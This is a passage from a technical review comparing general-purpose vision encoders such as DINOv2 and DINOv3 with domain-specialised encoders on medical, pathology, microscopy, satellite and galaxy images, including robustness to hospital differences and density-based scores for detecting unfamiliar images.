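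| Lymph-node slides, tumour or none | AUROC | 84.0 | UNI, 96.5 |
| Tumours in whole-body PET/CT | Dice | 14.5 | VSmTrans, 62.5 |

Here AUROC compares scans with the disease and scans without it. Dice measures how well a predicted region $A$ overlaps the true region $B$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

On chest X-rays, DINOv3 is within about a point of BiomedCLIP, which learned from 15 million captioned images in research articles. Its lead over CT-CLIP on CT scans is larger but harder to interpret, because CT-CLIP learned from only about 50,000 scans and Liu and colleagues appear to have trained a probe on the labels only for DINOv3.

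The endoscopy results depend on how fine a distinction the task requires. The large DINOv3 separated surgical instruments from the background with an overlap of 92.2%, the best score in the comparison. When it also had to distinguish instrument types, its score fell to 64.0, against 76.2 for the best specialised network that needed no prompts. In another collection, the small version outlined polyps better than a specialised network (93.9 against 86.3). But on regions doctors had marked only as suspicious, no version of DINOv3 scored above 43.8, while the specialised network reached 82.6.

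The 73.7 for organs and tumours is the mean of the base model's ten scores. The paper gives 71.3, which doesn't match those scores. By either figure, frozen DINOv3 is close to an early 3D U-Net (72.8) and far below nnU-Net, a specialised network trained afresh for each task. In Liu and colleagues' table, nnU-Net is also more than three points ahead of the large DINOv3 on both lungs and spleens, although they credit the large DINOv3 with the best results on both.

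### Objects, texture or something simpler?

Liu and colleagues hypothesize that Instagram pictures taught DINOv3 to represent objects and shapes. That would help with X-rays and CT, where disease often changes the shape of a structure. It would help less with tissue slides, where fine texture matters, or with PET, which shows metabolism. They did not test this explanation against others, but some of their scores and a test by another group are relevant.

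DINOv3 did well on X-rays and CT scans, which are grey, and badly on tissue slides, which are in full colour, so missing colour can't explain why it did worse on the slides.

The size of the trained part matters more for some tasks than others. For PET and electron microscopy, the specialised networks learned all their weights from the task, while DINOv3 had only a small trainable decoder, so the comparison is uneven. The slide test was fairer. Liu and colleagues cut each slide into tiles of 224 × 224 pixels, ran each tile through a frozen encoder, and combined the projected tile features $h_i$ into one vector for the slide:

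$$z = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1$$

A small network learned the weights $a_i$, so that suspicious tiles could count for more. UNI and DINOv3 were both tested this way, so the main difference is the encoder. UNI was trained on tissue slides with DINOv2's method, so its advantage probably comes from its training images.

DINOv2's web-trained features still capture much of the texture needed to tell tumour from normal tissue. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested the base version of DINOv2 on single tiles of lymph-node tissue. Classifying each tile by its nearest neighbours in DINOv2's feature space gave a balanced accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 92.6% to 98.8% for 20 pathology encoders.

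A gap of a few points on single tiles can become a large gap on whole slides. Suppose 8% of normal tiles have features that resemble those of tumour. A slide of 5,000 tiles would then have about 400 false alarms, which could easily hide a small metastasis that covers 50 tiles. This might explain DINOv3's poor slide scores even if the model has no general difficulty with texture, although the tile test used DINOv2.

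In electron microscopy, resolution is a serious rival explanation. The task is to trace each neuron through a stack of images. Liu and colleagues scored it by *variation of information*, which adds up two kinds of mistake, splitting one neuron and merging several. If $S$ is the predicted segmentation and $T$ the true one,

$$\text{VOI} = H(S \mid T) + H(T \mid S),$$

where $H$ is entropy and 0 is perfect. On the easiest set of fly-brain images, the small, base and large DINOv3 scored 3.94, 3.54 and 1.78, against 0.57 for the best specialised network. DINOv3 produces one vector for every 16 × 16 pixels. At 4 nanometres per pixel, that is a square 64 nanometres wide, while a cell membrane is only about 10 nanometres thick. The decoder therefore has to work out the position of a boundary inside a patch from a single vector.

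Patch size can't be the whole cause, because all three versions use the same patches and the large one has less than half the error of the small one. Liu and colleagues say every version's errors are an order of magnitude worse than those of specialised networks. That roughly fits the small version on some sets, but the large version's error on this set is only three times the best. The results apply only to frozen encoders. *nnFoundation* (2026) reports that a 3D network pretrained on radiology scans and then retrained on electron or light microscopy did better than one trained from scratch. That evidence is thin, since one of its datasets had a single validation image.

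The PET results fit the proposed explanation least well. Given CT alone, every version of DINOv3 had a Dice score of zero on both tumour collections. With PET alone, the best scores were 10.9 on whole-body scans and 21.4 on head and neck scans. If DINOv3 captured anatomy in CT but not metabolism in PET, it should have done better with CT. However, CT may show these tumours too faintly, and none of the specialised networks was given CT alone for comparison. With both kinds of scan, the large DINOv3 marked 71% of the tumour volume in whole-body images, but only 7.5% of what it marked was tumour. The healthy brain, heart and bladder also take up the PET tracer, so the decoder may have been marking every bright area. On head and neck scans, the small version scored 40.1 with both inputs, within the range of the specialised networks (30.0 to 55.9).

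### Chest X-rays at higher resolution

The clearest evidence on resolution comes from chest X-rays. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, used 816,183 images from seven collections. They mostly retrained the whole encoder, so their main results compare DINOv2, DINOv3 and supervised ImageNet training as starting points. They also trained a small classifier on frozen features from the largest DINOv3 model, which has 7 billion weights. The table gives AUROC for six of the collections. All columns except the last are for a retrained vision transformer with 86 million weights.

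| Collection | ImageNet, 224 px | DINOv2, 224 px | DINOv3, 224 px | ImageNet, 512 px | DINOv2, 512 px | DINOv3, 512 px | Frozen 7B, 512 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 (US) | 79.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| CheXpert (US) | 79.7 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 80.7 | 81.4 | 81.9 | 78.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR (US) | 79.9 | 80.9 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 78.9 |
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 88.3 | 89.2 | 90.2 | 86.4 | 89.1 | 90.3 | 86.8 |
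| UKA-CXR (Germany) | 87.7 | 88.1 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 85.4 |
| Pedi-CXR (children, Vietnam) | 73.2 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 69.4 |

At 224 pixels, DINOv3 was no better than DINOv2 on most collections. At 512 pixels, it scored higher on all the adult collections, by 0.5 to 1.3 points in the table. The gains from higher resolution were largest for small lesions and for findings that depend on a sharp boundary, while an enlarged heart was about as easy to detect at either size. This makes sense because shrinking an image discards detail before the encoder receives it, whatever data the encoder was trained on. If an X-ray covers 40 centimetres, a nodule one centimetre wide is about 6 pixels across at 224 pixels and 13 at 512.

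Raising the resolution further, to 1,024 pixels, significantly improved only 2 of 15 comparisons and made each pass through the training data take about six times as long. Liu and colleagues' frozen encoders also did best on ChestX-ray14 at 512 pixels. On children's X-rays, neither the resolution nor the starting point made a clear difference, perhaps because that collection is small and has only three labels.

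In five of the six collections, freezing the encoder made a bigger difference at 512 pixels than the choice of starting point. The exception was VinDr-CXR, where the ImageNet start did unusually badly at that size. In every row of the table, the frozen 7-billion-weight encoder at 512 pixels did worse than the small network trained from an ordinary ImageNet start at 224 pixels. Someone with many thousands of labelled X-rays should probably retrain a smaller encoder. The results are weaker evidence for a clinic with 200 labelled images, since every collection had thousands to train on.

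Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues then trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, which come from other hospitals. AUROC fell by only 0.9 to 2.7 points, and DINOv3 at 512 pixels remained the best starting point. But all three collections are American, and AUROC depends only on how the scans rank. It can therefore stay the same even when every score at a hospital is too high, which could lead to many wrong diagnoses at a fixed threshold.

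DINOv3's advantage also depends on good labels. When 40% of the training labels in VinDr-CXR were wrong, DINOv3's AUROC fell from 90.3 to 77.9, below the 80.7 for a model initialized with ImageNet weights.

### Fluorescent cells

Microscope images of cells are a good test of the idea that web-trained encoders lack fine texture, because a drug may change only the pattern inside a cell. *MorphoHELM* (Hayir, Crawford and Lu, 2026) used Cell Painting images, in which six fluorescent dyes mark different parts of the cell. One task took images of cells treated with one compound and checked whether the most similar images came from other compounds with the same mechanism of action. Frozen DINOv2 did this better than encoders trained on microscope images. Across all the benchmark's tasks, however, hand-designed measurements from the program CellProfiler were the strongest general choice.

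*Generalization of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Protein Localization Across Microscopy Domains* (2026) reports a similar result for the original DINO. A version trained on ImageNet was about as good at locating proteins inside cells as one trained on cell images, with F1 scores of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. Both findings are hard to reconcile with a general weakness on fine texture.

Hayir and colleagues also ran their searches under increasingly strict rules. Matching images could at first come from anywhere, then only from another experimental batch, and finally only from another institution. Every method got worse. Across institutions, fewer than 5% of searches found a statistically significant number of compounds with the right mechanism, which is no better than chance. The laboratories had followed similar procedures, and the team had corrected for differences between plates. The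 problem was easy to miss on an earlier benchmark, RxRx1, where models scored over 80% at first but only about 40% once the test images came from new batches.

### Slides grouped by hospital

Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, so the same tumour can look pinker or sharper in one place than another. Pathology encoders, many of them trained with DINOv2's method, learn from large numbers of slides, but their features still reflect these differences. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten such encoders on 2,000 image patches from five centres, covering five types of cancer. A simple classifier trained on the features identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the type of cancer with only 69% to 83%.

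To compare the two influences, they looked at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours in feature space and defined a *robustness index*:

$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same type of cancer}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

Both counts are totals over all patches. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI scored 0.88 and Phikon-v2 0.74.

A later benchmark, PathoROB, covers 20 encoders and 34 centres and changed the formula. It ignores neighbours that match on both counts or on neither, since they don't show which influence is stronger. If $SO$ counts neighbours with the same biology from another hospital, and $OS$ counts neighbours with other biology from the same hospital, then

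$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

This runs from 0 to 1, so scores on the two versions can't be compared. Take an invented tumour tile from hospital A with ten neighbours:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| **Tumour** | 5 | 1 |
| **Normal** | 3 | 1 |

The older index is $6/8 = 0.75$, and PathoROB's is $1/(1+3) = 0.25$. A vote among the neighbours still gives the right answer, by six to four. But if hospital A had contributed no tumour tiles to the probe's training data, the five tumour tiles from that hospital would be missing from the neighbours, and the vote would be four to one for "normal". BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that helped to develop PathoROB, describes a real case of this kind, in which a model classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because it had associated that hospital with healthy tissue.

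PathoROB's index has weaknesses too. Grisi and colleagues point out that a tile counts only if at least one informative neighbour is among its nearest few. On the lymph-node collection Camelyon, that was true of just 10% to 46% of tiles, depending on the pathology encoder. They propose a margin that covers every tile. With $d_{SO}$ and $d_{OS}$ as the mean distances to the five nearest neighbours of each kind,

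$$m = \frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

A positive margin means that the same biology from another hospital is closer than other biology from the same hospital. Their results on Camelyon include DINOv2 as a control:

| Encoder | Tumour or normal, accuracy | Hospital, accuracy | Robustness index | Median margin | Tiles with no positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
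| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2, base | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

DINOv2 was the worst of the 21 encoders at recognising tumours, yet its robustness index was higher than those of 12 of the 20 pathology encoders. Training on slides improved the features for recognising disease, but in most cases it also made the hospital easier to identify. This may be because DINOv2's image-level loss trains the network to match two crops of one tile, which always come from the same hospital, so the hospital's stain and scanner help to match them. The colour distortions used in training weaken that cue but may not remove it. A network trained on web pictures has little use for the exact shade of a tissue stain.

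As with traces of the camera, a strong hospital trace doesn't always cause errors. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on Camelyon16 and tested them on slides from hospitals outside that dataset. UNI's accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.7%, despite its robustness index of 0.108. Presumably the diagnosis was only weakly correlated with the hospital in the training slides, so the classifier didn't learn to rely on the trace. The small DINOv3's accuracy fell more, from 84.7% to 76.1%. Its precision fell from 89.8% to 58.9% while its recall rose, so it was labeling too many slides as cancerous.

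Grisi and colleagues tested the risk by training probes on data in which diagnosis was more and more strongly correlated with hospital. Probes on encoders with higher margins lost less accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.88 on Camelyon).

### Covering a field and covering its variation

Training on more slides, from more places, seems to help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness in an early version of PathoROB, and BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data did best. But variety alone isn't enough, because an encoder trained on slides from many hospitals can still learn to tell the hospitals apart. Phikon and Midnight-12k both learned from TCGA, a public collection with slides from more than 140 institutions, and their robustness indices on Camelyon are 0.009 and 0.478, respectively.

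Pairs of images in which only the stain or scanner differs are a more direct remedy. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used a public set of sections from 46 kinds of human tissue, prepared with 13 staining protocols and digitised on seven scanners. During training, the network receives a tile from one combination of stain and scanner, and has to find the same spot among 900 tiles from another combination. If $z_{a,i}$ is the feature of spot $i$ under combination $a$, scaled to unit length, the loss is, apart from some extra weights,

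$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(z_{a,i} \cdot z_{b,i} / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_{a,i} \cdot z_{b,j} / \tau)}$$

with $\tau = 0.07$. All 900 candidates share one stain and one scanner, so those cues can't identify the right tile, and only the tissue can. Training fewer than 5% as many weights as the encoder contains, for at most 200 steps, raised Phikon-v2's average index on PathoROB from 0.470 to 0.836. The other six encoders ended between 0.888 and 0.909, and nearest-neighbour accuracy barely changed. The method used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, which probably flatters these scores a little.

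Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, similarly raised the average index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87, though they don't describe their training method. Before retraining, automatic clusters of Phikon-v2's features on Camelyon matched the hospital to some extent (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but didn't match the diagnosis at all. Afterwards, they matched the diagnosis at 0.67 and the hospital at 0.01. The retraining used no data from Camelyon's five hospitals. The original Phikon-v2 could already tell tumour from normal tissue 95% of the time, so its features did contain information about disease, but differences between hospitals had dominated the distances between features.

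Users who can't retrain the encoder can still vary the probe's training data. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several still performed well, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different stains.

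## When does training on a field's own images beat a general model?

The best pathology encoders were trained on tissue slides, and they recognise tumours better than encoders trained on web pictures. On galaxies, small encoders trained on only 11,000 images have beaten the small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3. But on colour satellite images, a general encoder usually does about as well as a specialised one, and sometimes much better.

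### DINOv3 on web images and on satellite images

The cleanest comparison comes from Meta, where Siméoni and colleagues trained the 6.7-billion-weight DINOv3 network on web images and a second network of the same design on satellite images. The satellite set, SAT-493M, contains 493 million colour images from the company Maxar. Each image is 512 pixels wide, and each pixel spans 0.6 metres of ground. They kept all the training settings the same except the colour normalisation and the length of training, then tested both encoders with their weights frozen.

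| Test | Web | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| GEO-Bench, mean of six classification tasks | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| GEO-Bench, mean of six segmentation tasks | 75.9 | 75.0 |
| LoveDA, land cover | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| iSAID, outlining objects | 71.4 | 64.8 |
| DIOR, detecting objects | 80.5 | 76.6 |
| Tree height, Open-Canopy (error in metres) | 2.17 | 2.02 |
| Tree height, SatLidar test set (error in metres) | 3.6 | 3.2 |
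| Tree height, NEON (error in metres) | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Tree height, São Paulo (error in metres) | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The web encoder has a small lead on GEO-Bench, a set of satellite tasks such as finding solar panels on roofs and outlining tree crowns, and a larger lead of 6.6 points on iSAID, where the model has to outline individual objects. Both encoders also score higher on average on GEO-Bench than DOFA and Prithvi-v2, two models built for satellite data, even though those two used extra colour bands and had all their weights retrained for each task.

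The satellite encoder is usually better at estimating tree height, which researchers need for monitoring forest carbon. Laser scans provide the correct heights for comparison. The advantage is modest, with 7% less error on Open-Canopy, which covers 87,000 square kilometres of France. On NEON, however, the web encoder's estimates account for slightly more of the variation in height. A 300-million-weight version of the satellite encoder also has a lower error there than the full-sized one, at 2.4 metres, so a difference of a tenth of a metre on this test probably means little.

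### Naming things and measuring them

Siméoni and colleagues attribute these results to the kind of task. They think estimating height, a physical quantity, depends on regularities of the sensor that a model can learn only from satellite images. Naming and outlining things depends more on broad visual knowledge, which a model can get from web images.

The individual GEO-Bench scores fit this account only partly. The satellite encoder's biggest lead, 62.3 to 57.9, is on ForestNet, where the task is to identify what caused a patch of deforestation. Without ForestNet, the web encoder's lead in classification would be 1.4 points instead of 0.5. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) compared 100 encoders in *geo-eval-harness* and also found the satellite version ahead on ForestNet, by 57.6 to 55.6. But the test has only 993 images, and the typical margin of error in their comparison was 3 points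 either way.

Resolution is another possible explanation. Siméoni and colleagues rescaled the Open-Canopy images to match the resolution of the Maxar images used to train the satellite encoder, whereas the GEO-Bench tasks come at many resolutions. Open-Canopy and GEO-Bench therefore differ both in the kind of task and in how closely the resolution matches the training images, and nobody has separated the two effects.

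The web encoder also trained for much longer, with a main phase of a million steps against the satellite encoder's 100,000. At 4,096 images per step, the satellite encoder processed about 410 million images, too few to cover all of SAT-493M once. Meta also balanced much of the web data by subject but sampled the satellite images at random, so they presumably show a lot of forest and farmland and very few tennis courts. These differences make the web encoder's wins weaker evidence against satellite data, and the satellite encoder's wins on tree height more impressive.

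Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar (2026) provide some support for the tennis-court explanation in *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing*. They compared the 300-million-weight versions of both encoders on five collections of aerial and satellite scenes, training each probe on 10% of the images. The satellite encoder scored lower on all five, by 1.6 to 22.5 points. On RESISC45, which has 45 kinds of scene, its accuracy was 34.7 points lower on basketball courts and 33.0 points lower on tennis courts, but only 0.4 points lower on deserts and 5.9 points higher on mountains.

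This suggests that which encoder does better may depend on whether the images show man-made objects or open landscape, which would also explain the results on iSAID, ForestNet and tree height. It doesn't explain why the web encoder is slightly better on EuroSAT, a set of land-cover images in which each pixel covers 10 metres and small objects are invisible.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how one uses the features. Agrawal and colleagues' main results use the class token, which was a poor summary for the satellite encoder. On UC Merced, the collection with the biggest gap, averaging the patch features instead raised the satellite encoder's accuracy from 72.7% to 84.9%. The web encoder scored 95.2% with either method.

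Lehmann and colleagues averaged the tokens by default and used larger training sets. The gap between their web and satellite encoders on RESISC45 was 4.0 points, compared with 12.4 in Agrawal and colleagues' test. Over six classification collections, the web encoder averaged 76.8 and the satellite encoder 76.7. Over 14 segmentation collections, after light retraining of both, they scored 64.5 and 64.2. So with plenty of labels and well-chosen features, the choice between them hardly matters on average. It can matter a great deal when labels are very scarce, as when Agrawal and colleagues used one labelled image per class on UC Merced and the satellite encoder was 46 points behind.

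### Other ways of using satellite images

Some encoders have learned a lot from satellite images, though DINOv3's results might suggest that such images are poor training data. SatDINO applies the original DINO method to Functional Map of the World, a satellite collection organised around buildings and land use. Agrawal and colleagues found that it beat the ImageNet-trained DINO on all five test collections, though only by 0.1 to 1.9 points with a linear probe. It also beat the web-trained DINOv3 of the same size on three of the five, although DINOv3 had a far larger training collection and a much larger teacher.

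Training on a field's own images isn't always enough to beat a general model. SatMAE and Scale-MAE are both masked autoencoders trained on Functional Map of the World. Compared with a masked autoencoder of the same size trained on ImageNet, Scale-MAE did better on four of the five collections and SatMAE did worse on all five. One difference between them is that Scale-MAE's training accounts for how much ground a pixel covers.

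A system can also label aerial pictures without training on satellite images. *DINO Soars* (Faulkenberry and Prasad, 2026) describes one that assigns each pixel a word from a list. It starts from the web-trained DINOv3 and a text encoder that Meta matched to it, which together measure how similar each patch is to each word. These similarities alone gave an average overlap of 28.8 on four collections. Faulkenberry and Prasad then added a network that cleans up the similarity maps, trained only on everyday photographs showing 41 relevant kinds of thing, which raised the average to 56.5.

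The best competitor, SegEarth-OV, had trained on unlabeled satellite images. The paper lists SegEarth-OV's average as 48.0, but the four scores in the same row average 42.1, so the new system's lead is larger than the listed average suggests. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining data, because the competing systems differ in design and nobody tested the new system with the satellite DINOv3.

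The system was weakest on rural scenes. In one example, it labelled a field of crops as bare ground and another area as grass. SegEarth-OV made a similar mistake, but two systems trained on labelled satellite images did not. Everyday photographs rarely show crops and grass from above. *Standalone DINOv3 for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation in Remote Sensing* (2026) adds that a frozen encoder makes it harder to recover fine detail and to process very large images, because the features can't adapt.

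### Small encoders trained on galaxies

The strongest result for specialised training comes from Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*. LeJEPA is a simpler alternative to the DINO method, with no teacher network and no prototypes. If $z_v$ is the feature of crop $v$, $V$ is the number of crops and $\mu$ is the average feature of the large crops, the loss for one image is roughly

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \lVert \mu - z_v \rVert^2 + \lambda\, R(z)$$

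The first term pulls the features of an image's crops together. The second, $R$, prevents collapse by penalising a batch whose features don't follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction.

Balestriero and LeCun trained several small networks this way on Galaxy10, which has about 11,000 training images of ten types of galaxy. They made 400 passes through the images without labels, then trained linear probes with different numbers of labels. The table shows accuracy in percent. For the last column, they also retrained the encoder.

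| Encoder | Pretrained on | 1 label per class | 10 labels | 100 labels | All labels | All labels, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Galaxies | 31.1 | 60.6 | 74.8 | 78.2 | 83.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Nano | Galaxies | 28.7 | 59.5 | 72.6 | 76.5 | 82.7 |
| LeViT-128 | Galaxies | 25.9 | 52.4 | 64.4 | 69.0 | 79.4 |
| DINOv3, small | Web | 30.2 | 51.5 | 65.9 | 71.4 | 81.6 |
| DINOv2, small | Web | 27.7 | 47.7 | 62.5 | 67.6 | 78.3 |

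With ten labels per class, the galaxy-trained ResNet-34 was 9 points ahead of DINOv3. With all the labels, its lead was 6.8 points, and retraining the encoders cut that to 1.7. LeViT-128, also trained on galaxies, did worse than DINOv3 in most of these tests.

The ResNet-34 has about as many weights as the small DINO models, so the comparison is fair on size. But Balestriero and LeCun describe their result as a win over "massive-scale frontier models", and the DINO models in this comparison are among the smallest. The smallest DINOv2 was far behind the largest on hard photographs, so a larger one might do much better on galaxies too. Size doesn't guarantee a high score, however, since I-JEPA, a general encoder with 630 million weights, scored only 62.9% on Galaxy10.

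The effect of tuning is harder to judge. The galaxy encoders used LeJEPA's default settings, so a long search for good pretraining settings can't explain their success. The probe's settings could matter more. Lehmann and colleagues found that using a standard strength for a probe's regularisation, which keeps its weights small, can lower its score by up to 7.8 points compared with the best strength. That is larger than the ResNet-34's lead with all the labels. Resolution might also matter, since the experiment did not vary the size of the images given to the DINO models.

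The training method also differs between the two groups, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the galaxy images. To find out, someone would have to train LeJEPA on the same number of ordinary photographs and test it on galaxies, or train DINOv2 on Galaxy10.

### Retraining DINOv2 for the James Webb telescope

Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Photometric Redshifts in JWST Deep Fields*, cite earlier work in which pretraining on galaxy images beat pretraining on ImageNet photographs, both for classifying galaxies and for finding clumps of new stars. They suggest that noise and dynamic range (the ratio between the brightest and faintest parts of an image) could be responsible.

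Cheng, Fouesneau and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for JWST Galaxy Images and Low Resolution Spectra*, had to deal with both problems. They trained a network from scratch with DINOv2's method on 1.4 million galaxy images from the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), each taken through a single infrared filter. Many of DINOv2's default settings did not suit these images:

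- **Input:** one channel instead of three, with brightness compressed by the function $\operatorname{arcsinh}(x) = \ln(x + \sqrt{x^2+1})$. It is nearly linear for faint pixels and logarithmic for bright ones, so a galaxy's core doesn't drown out its edges.
- **Distortions:** rotations, flips and added sky noise, because a galaxy has no right way up and a shorter exposure would show the same galaxy with more noise.
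- **Patches:** 6 pixels wide and overlapping by half, instead of 14 pixels wide and separate. A large crop of 72 × 72 pixels then has 529 patches. Without rescaling, it would have room for only 25 of DINOv2's.
- **Masking:** at most 30% of the patches hidden instead of 50%, since most of each image is empty sky.
- **Size:** a narrower network and 16,384 prototypes instead of about 128,000, because the collection is about a hundredth the size of DINOv2's.
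- **Optimisation:** a lower learning rate, weight decay and KoLeo weight, and a slower-moving teacher, because training was unstable with the defaults.

The full run took about 40 hours on 20 A100 processors, which many research groups could afford. A linear probe on the frozen image features explained an average of 75% of the variation in three measures of a galaxy's shape.

The benefit for estimating a galaxy's mass in stars was smaller. For the nearer of the distant galaxies in the sample, the image features explained 78.0% of the variation in mass. The galaxy's brightness through the same filter alone explained 75.0%, with slightly less typical error. Cheng and colleagues raised the share explained to about 90% by adding spectra. Their study shows that astronomers can adapt the method, but they did not test an unmodified DINOv2, so it is unclear whether adapting it was necessary.

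### Which fields need their own encoder?

There are good reasons to rely on broad pretraining. Users don't have to pretrain their own model, one encoder serves many fields, and a very large image collection may already teach most of the shapes and textures that a specialised task needs. Siméoni and colleagues argue that general training can match or exceed satellite-specific methods where precise object boundaries matter. Results from their encoder trained on web images support this, as do Faulkenberry and Prasad's results.

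Supporters of specialised training can argue that a general encoder keeps the distinctions that help with ordinary pictures, while a scientist may need different ones. Balestriero and LeCun's results also weaken the objection that most fields have too few images. One compromise is to start from a general encoder and continue training it on the field's images. RemoteCLIP did this with CLIP and captioned satellite pictures. Agrawal and colleagues found that, with a linear probe, it beat CLIP by 0.4 to 1.7 points on all three collections it had not seen in training. Its weights barely differed from CLIP's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.999.

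The distance between a field's images and photographs seems to be a better guide than the number of images available. Balestriero and LeCun also trained small encoders on several collections of photographs and compared them with I-JEPA, which had learned from ImageNet:

| Images | Number for pretraining | Best small specialised encoder | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 1,020 | 82.2 | 85.8 |
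| Food | 75,750 | 78.4 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 70.4 | 86.9 |
| Galaxies | 11,008 | 77.3 | 62.9 |

I-JEPA outperformed the specialised encoders on all the photographs, even where the specialised encoder had 75,750 training images. It scored 14 points lower than the specialised encoder on galaxies, where that encoder had far fewer images. I-JEPA is more than 20 times larger than any of the specialised encoders, which probably helped it on photographs and makes its lower score on galaxies more striking. More unlabelled images should still help a specialised encoder if it trains for long enough to use them.

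The kind of task also matters, but not in the same way in every field. On satellite images, specialised training helped more with physical measurement than with naming things. The reverse may be true for galaxies. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) reports that I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, a related model trained on video, recovered physical properties of galaxies better than AstroPTv2, which was trained on astronomical images. However, I-JEPA did badly at naming types of galaxy. A more useful guide may be whether the differences that matter for a task also occur in ordinary photographs, which include outlines like that of a tennis court but mostly lack textures like that of a crop seen from space.

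Specialised encoders have the clearest advantage when the sensor records more than red, green and blue. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025) argues that satellite-specific training could really matter for extra bands and time series, and Lehmann and colleagues' results support this for extra bands. On flood mapping with Sentinel-2 satellite images, DINOv3 trained on web images scored 76.3 using colour alone, while OlmoEarth, a model built for many bands, scored 88.8. Across four classification collections, the best OlmoEarth model averaged 78.4 with all bands, and no colour-only encoder averaged above 75.8.

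OlmoEarth's advantage comes from the bands beyond red, green and blue. Without them, the OlmoEarth models lost 5.1 to 12.9 points, which would put the best one below the web DINOv3's 75.0. But a general encoder can't easily use these extra bands. When Lehmann and colleagues added them to the input of 53 general models, reusing the models' weights for red, green and blue, 49 got worse. The web DINOv3 fell from 75.0 to 69.7.

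Extra bands can raise scores a lot even without pretraining. On a test of recognising tree species from the air, a network with random, untrained weights scored 48.5 using colour alone and 64.2 using all the bands. DINOv3 pretrained on web images scored 65.2 using colour alone.

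## Does the encoder itself register that an image is unfamiliar?

The comparisons so far needed labelled test images, which a user in a new field may not have. Most detectors of unusual images compare each new image with reference images that the user has to choose. Two other signals come from the encoder alone: how sharply its features change when the pixels change slightly, and the length of the feature vector. Either might indicate that an image is unlike the pretraining data, which users of DINOv2 can't inspect. Both are plausible in theory, but there is little evidence yet that they work for DINOv2.

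### Density from slopes

Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gaussian Embeddings* that a well-trained encoder contains an estimate of how common each kind of input was in its training data. They call their measure JEPA-SCORE, after joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn to give similar features to different views of one input while keeping the features of different inputs apart. They count DINOv2 among these models.

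The idea is easiest to follow with a single number instead of an image. Suppose the inputs follow a standard normal distribution with density $p$, and the encoder is an increasing function $f$ whose outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. A narrow interval of width $dx$ around $x$ holds a share $p(x)\,dx$ of the inputs. Since the outputs are evenly spread, that share has to fill a stretch of length $p(x)\,dx$, so the slope of $f$ equals the density:

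$$f'(x) = p(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2}, \qquad \log f'(x) \approx -0.92 - \frac{x^2}{2}$$

The log slope of $f$ is −0.92 at the mean and −5.42 at three standard deviations. Someone who had only $f$ could measure its slope at $x$ and learn how common $x$ was in the data.

For an image, the slope becomes the Jacobian matrix $J_f(x)$, which has an entry for every pair of feature and pixel value. Its singular values $\sigma_k$ measure how strongly the encoder stretches small changes to the image along a set of perpendicular directions. The score adds up their logarithms:

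$$\text{JEPA-SCORE}(x) = \sum_k \log \sigma_k\big(J_f(x)\big)$$

A high value is supposed to mean a familiar image, so one has to flip the sign to get an OOD score.

The theorem behind this formula requires strong conditions. The features must follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction, in many dimensions. Such vectors have nearly equal lengths (with 1,536 dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared length is 3.6% of its mean), so they cover a sphere almost evenly. Training must also have reached its optimum, at which two distorted versions of a picture get identical features. The theorem treats each training image as an original picture plus a random distortion, and recovers the density of the originals by averaging over distortions. In practice, Balestriero and colleagues skip this average and use one version of each image.

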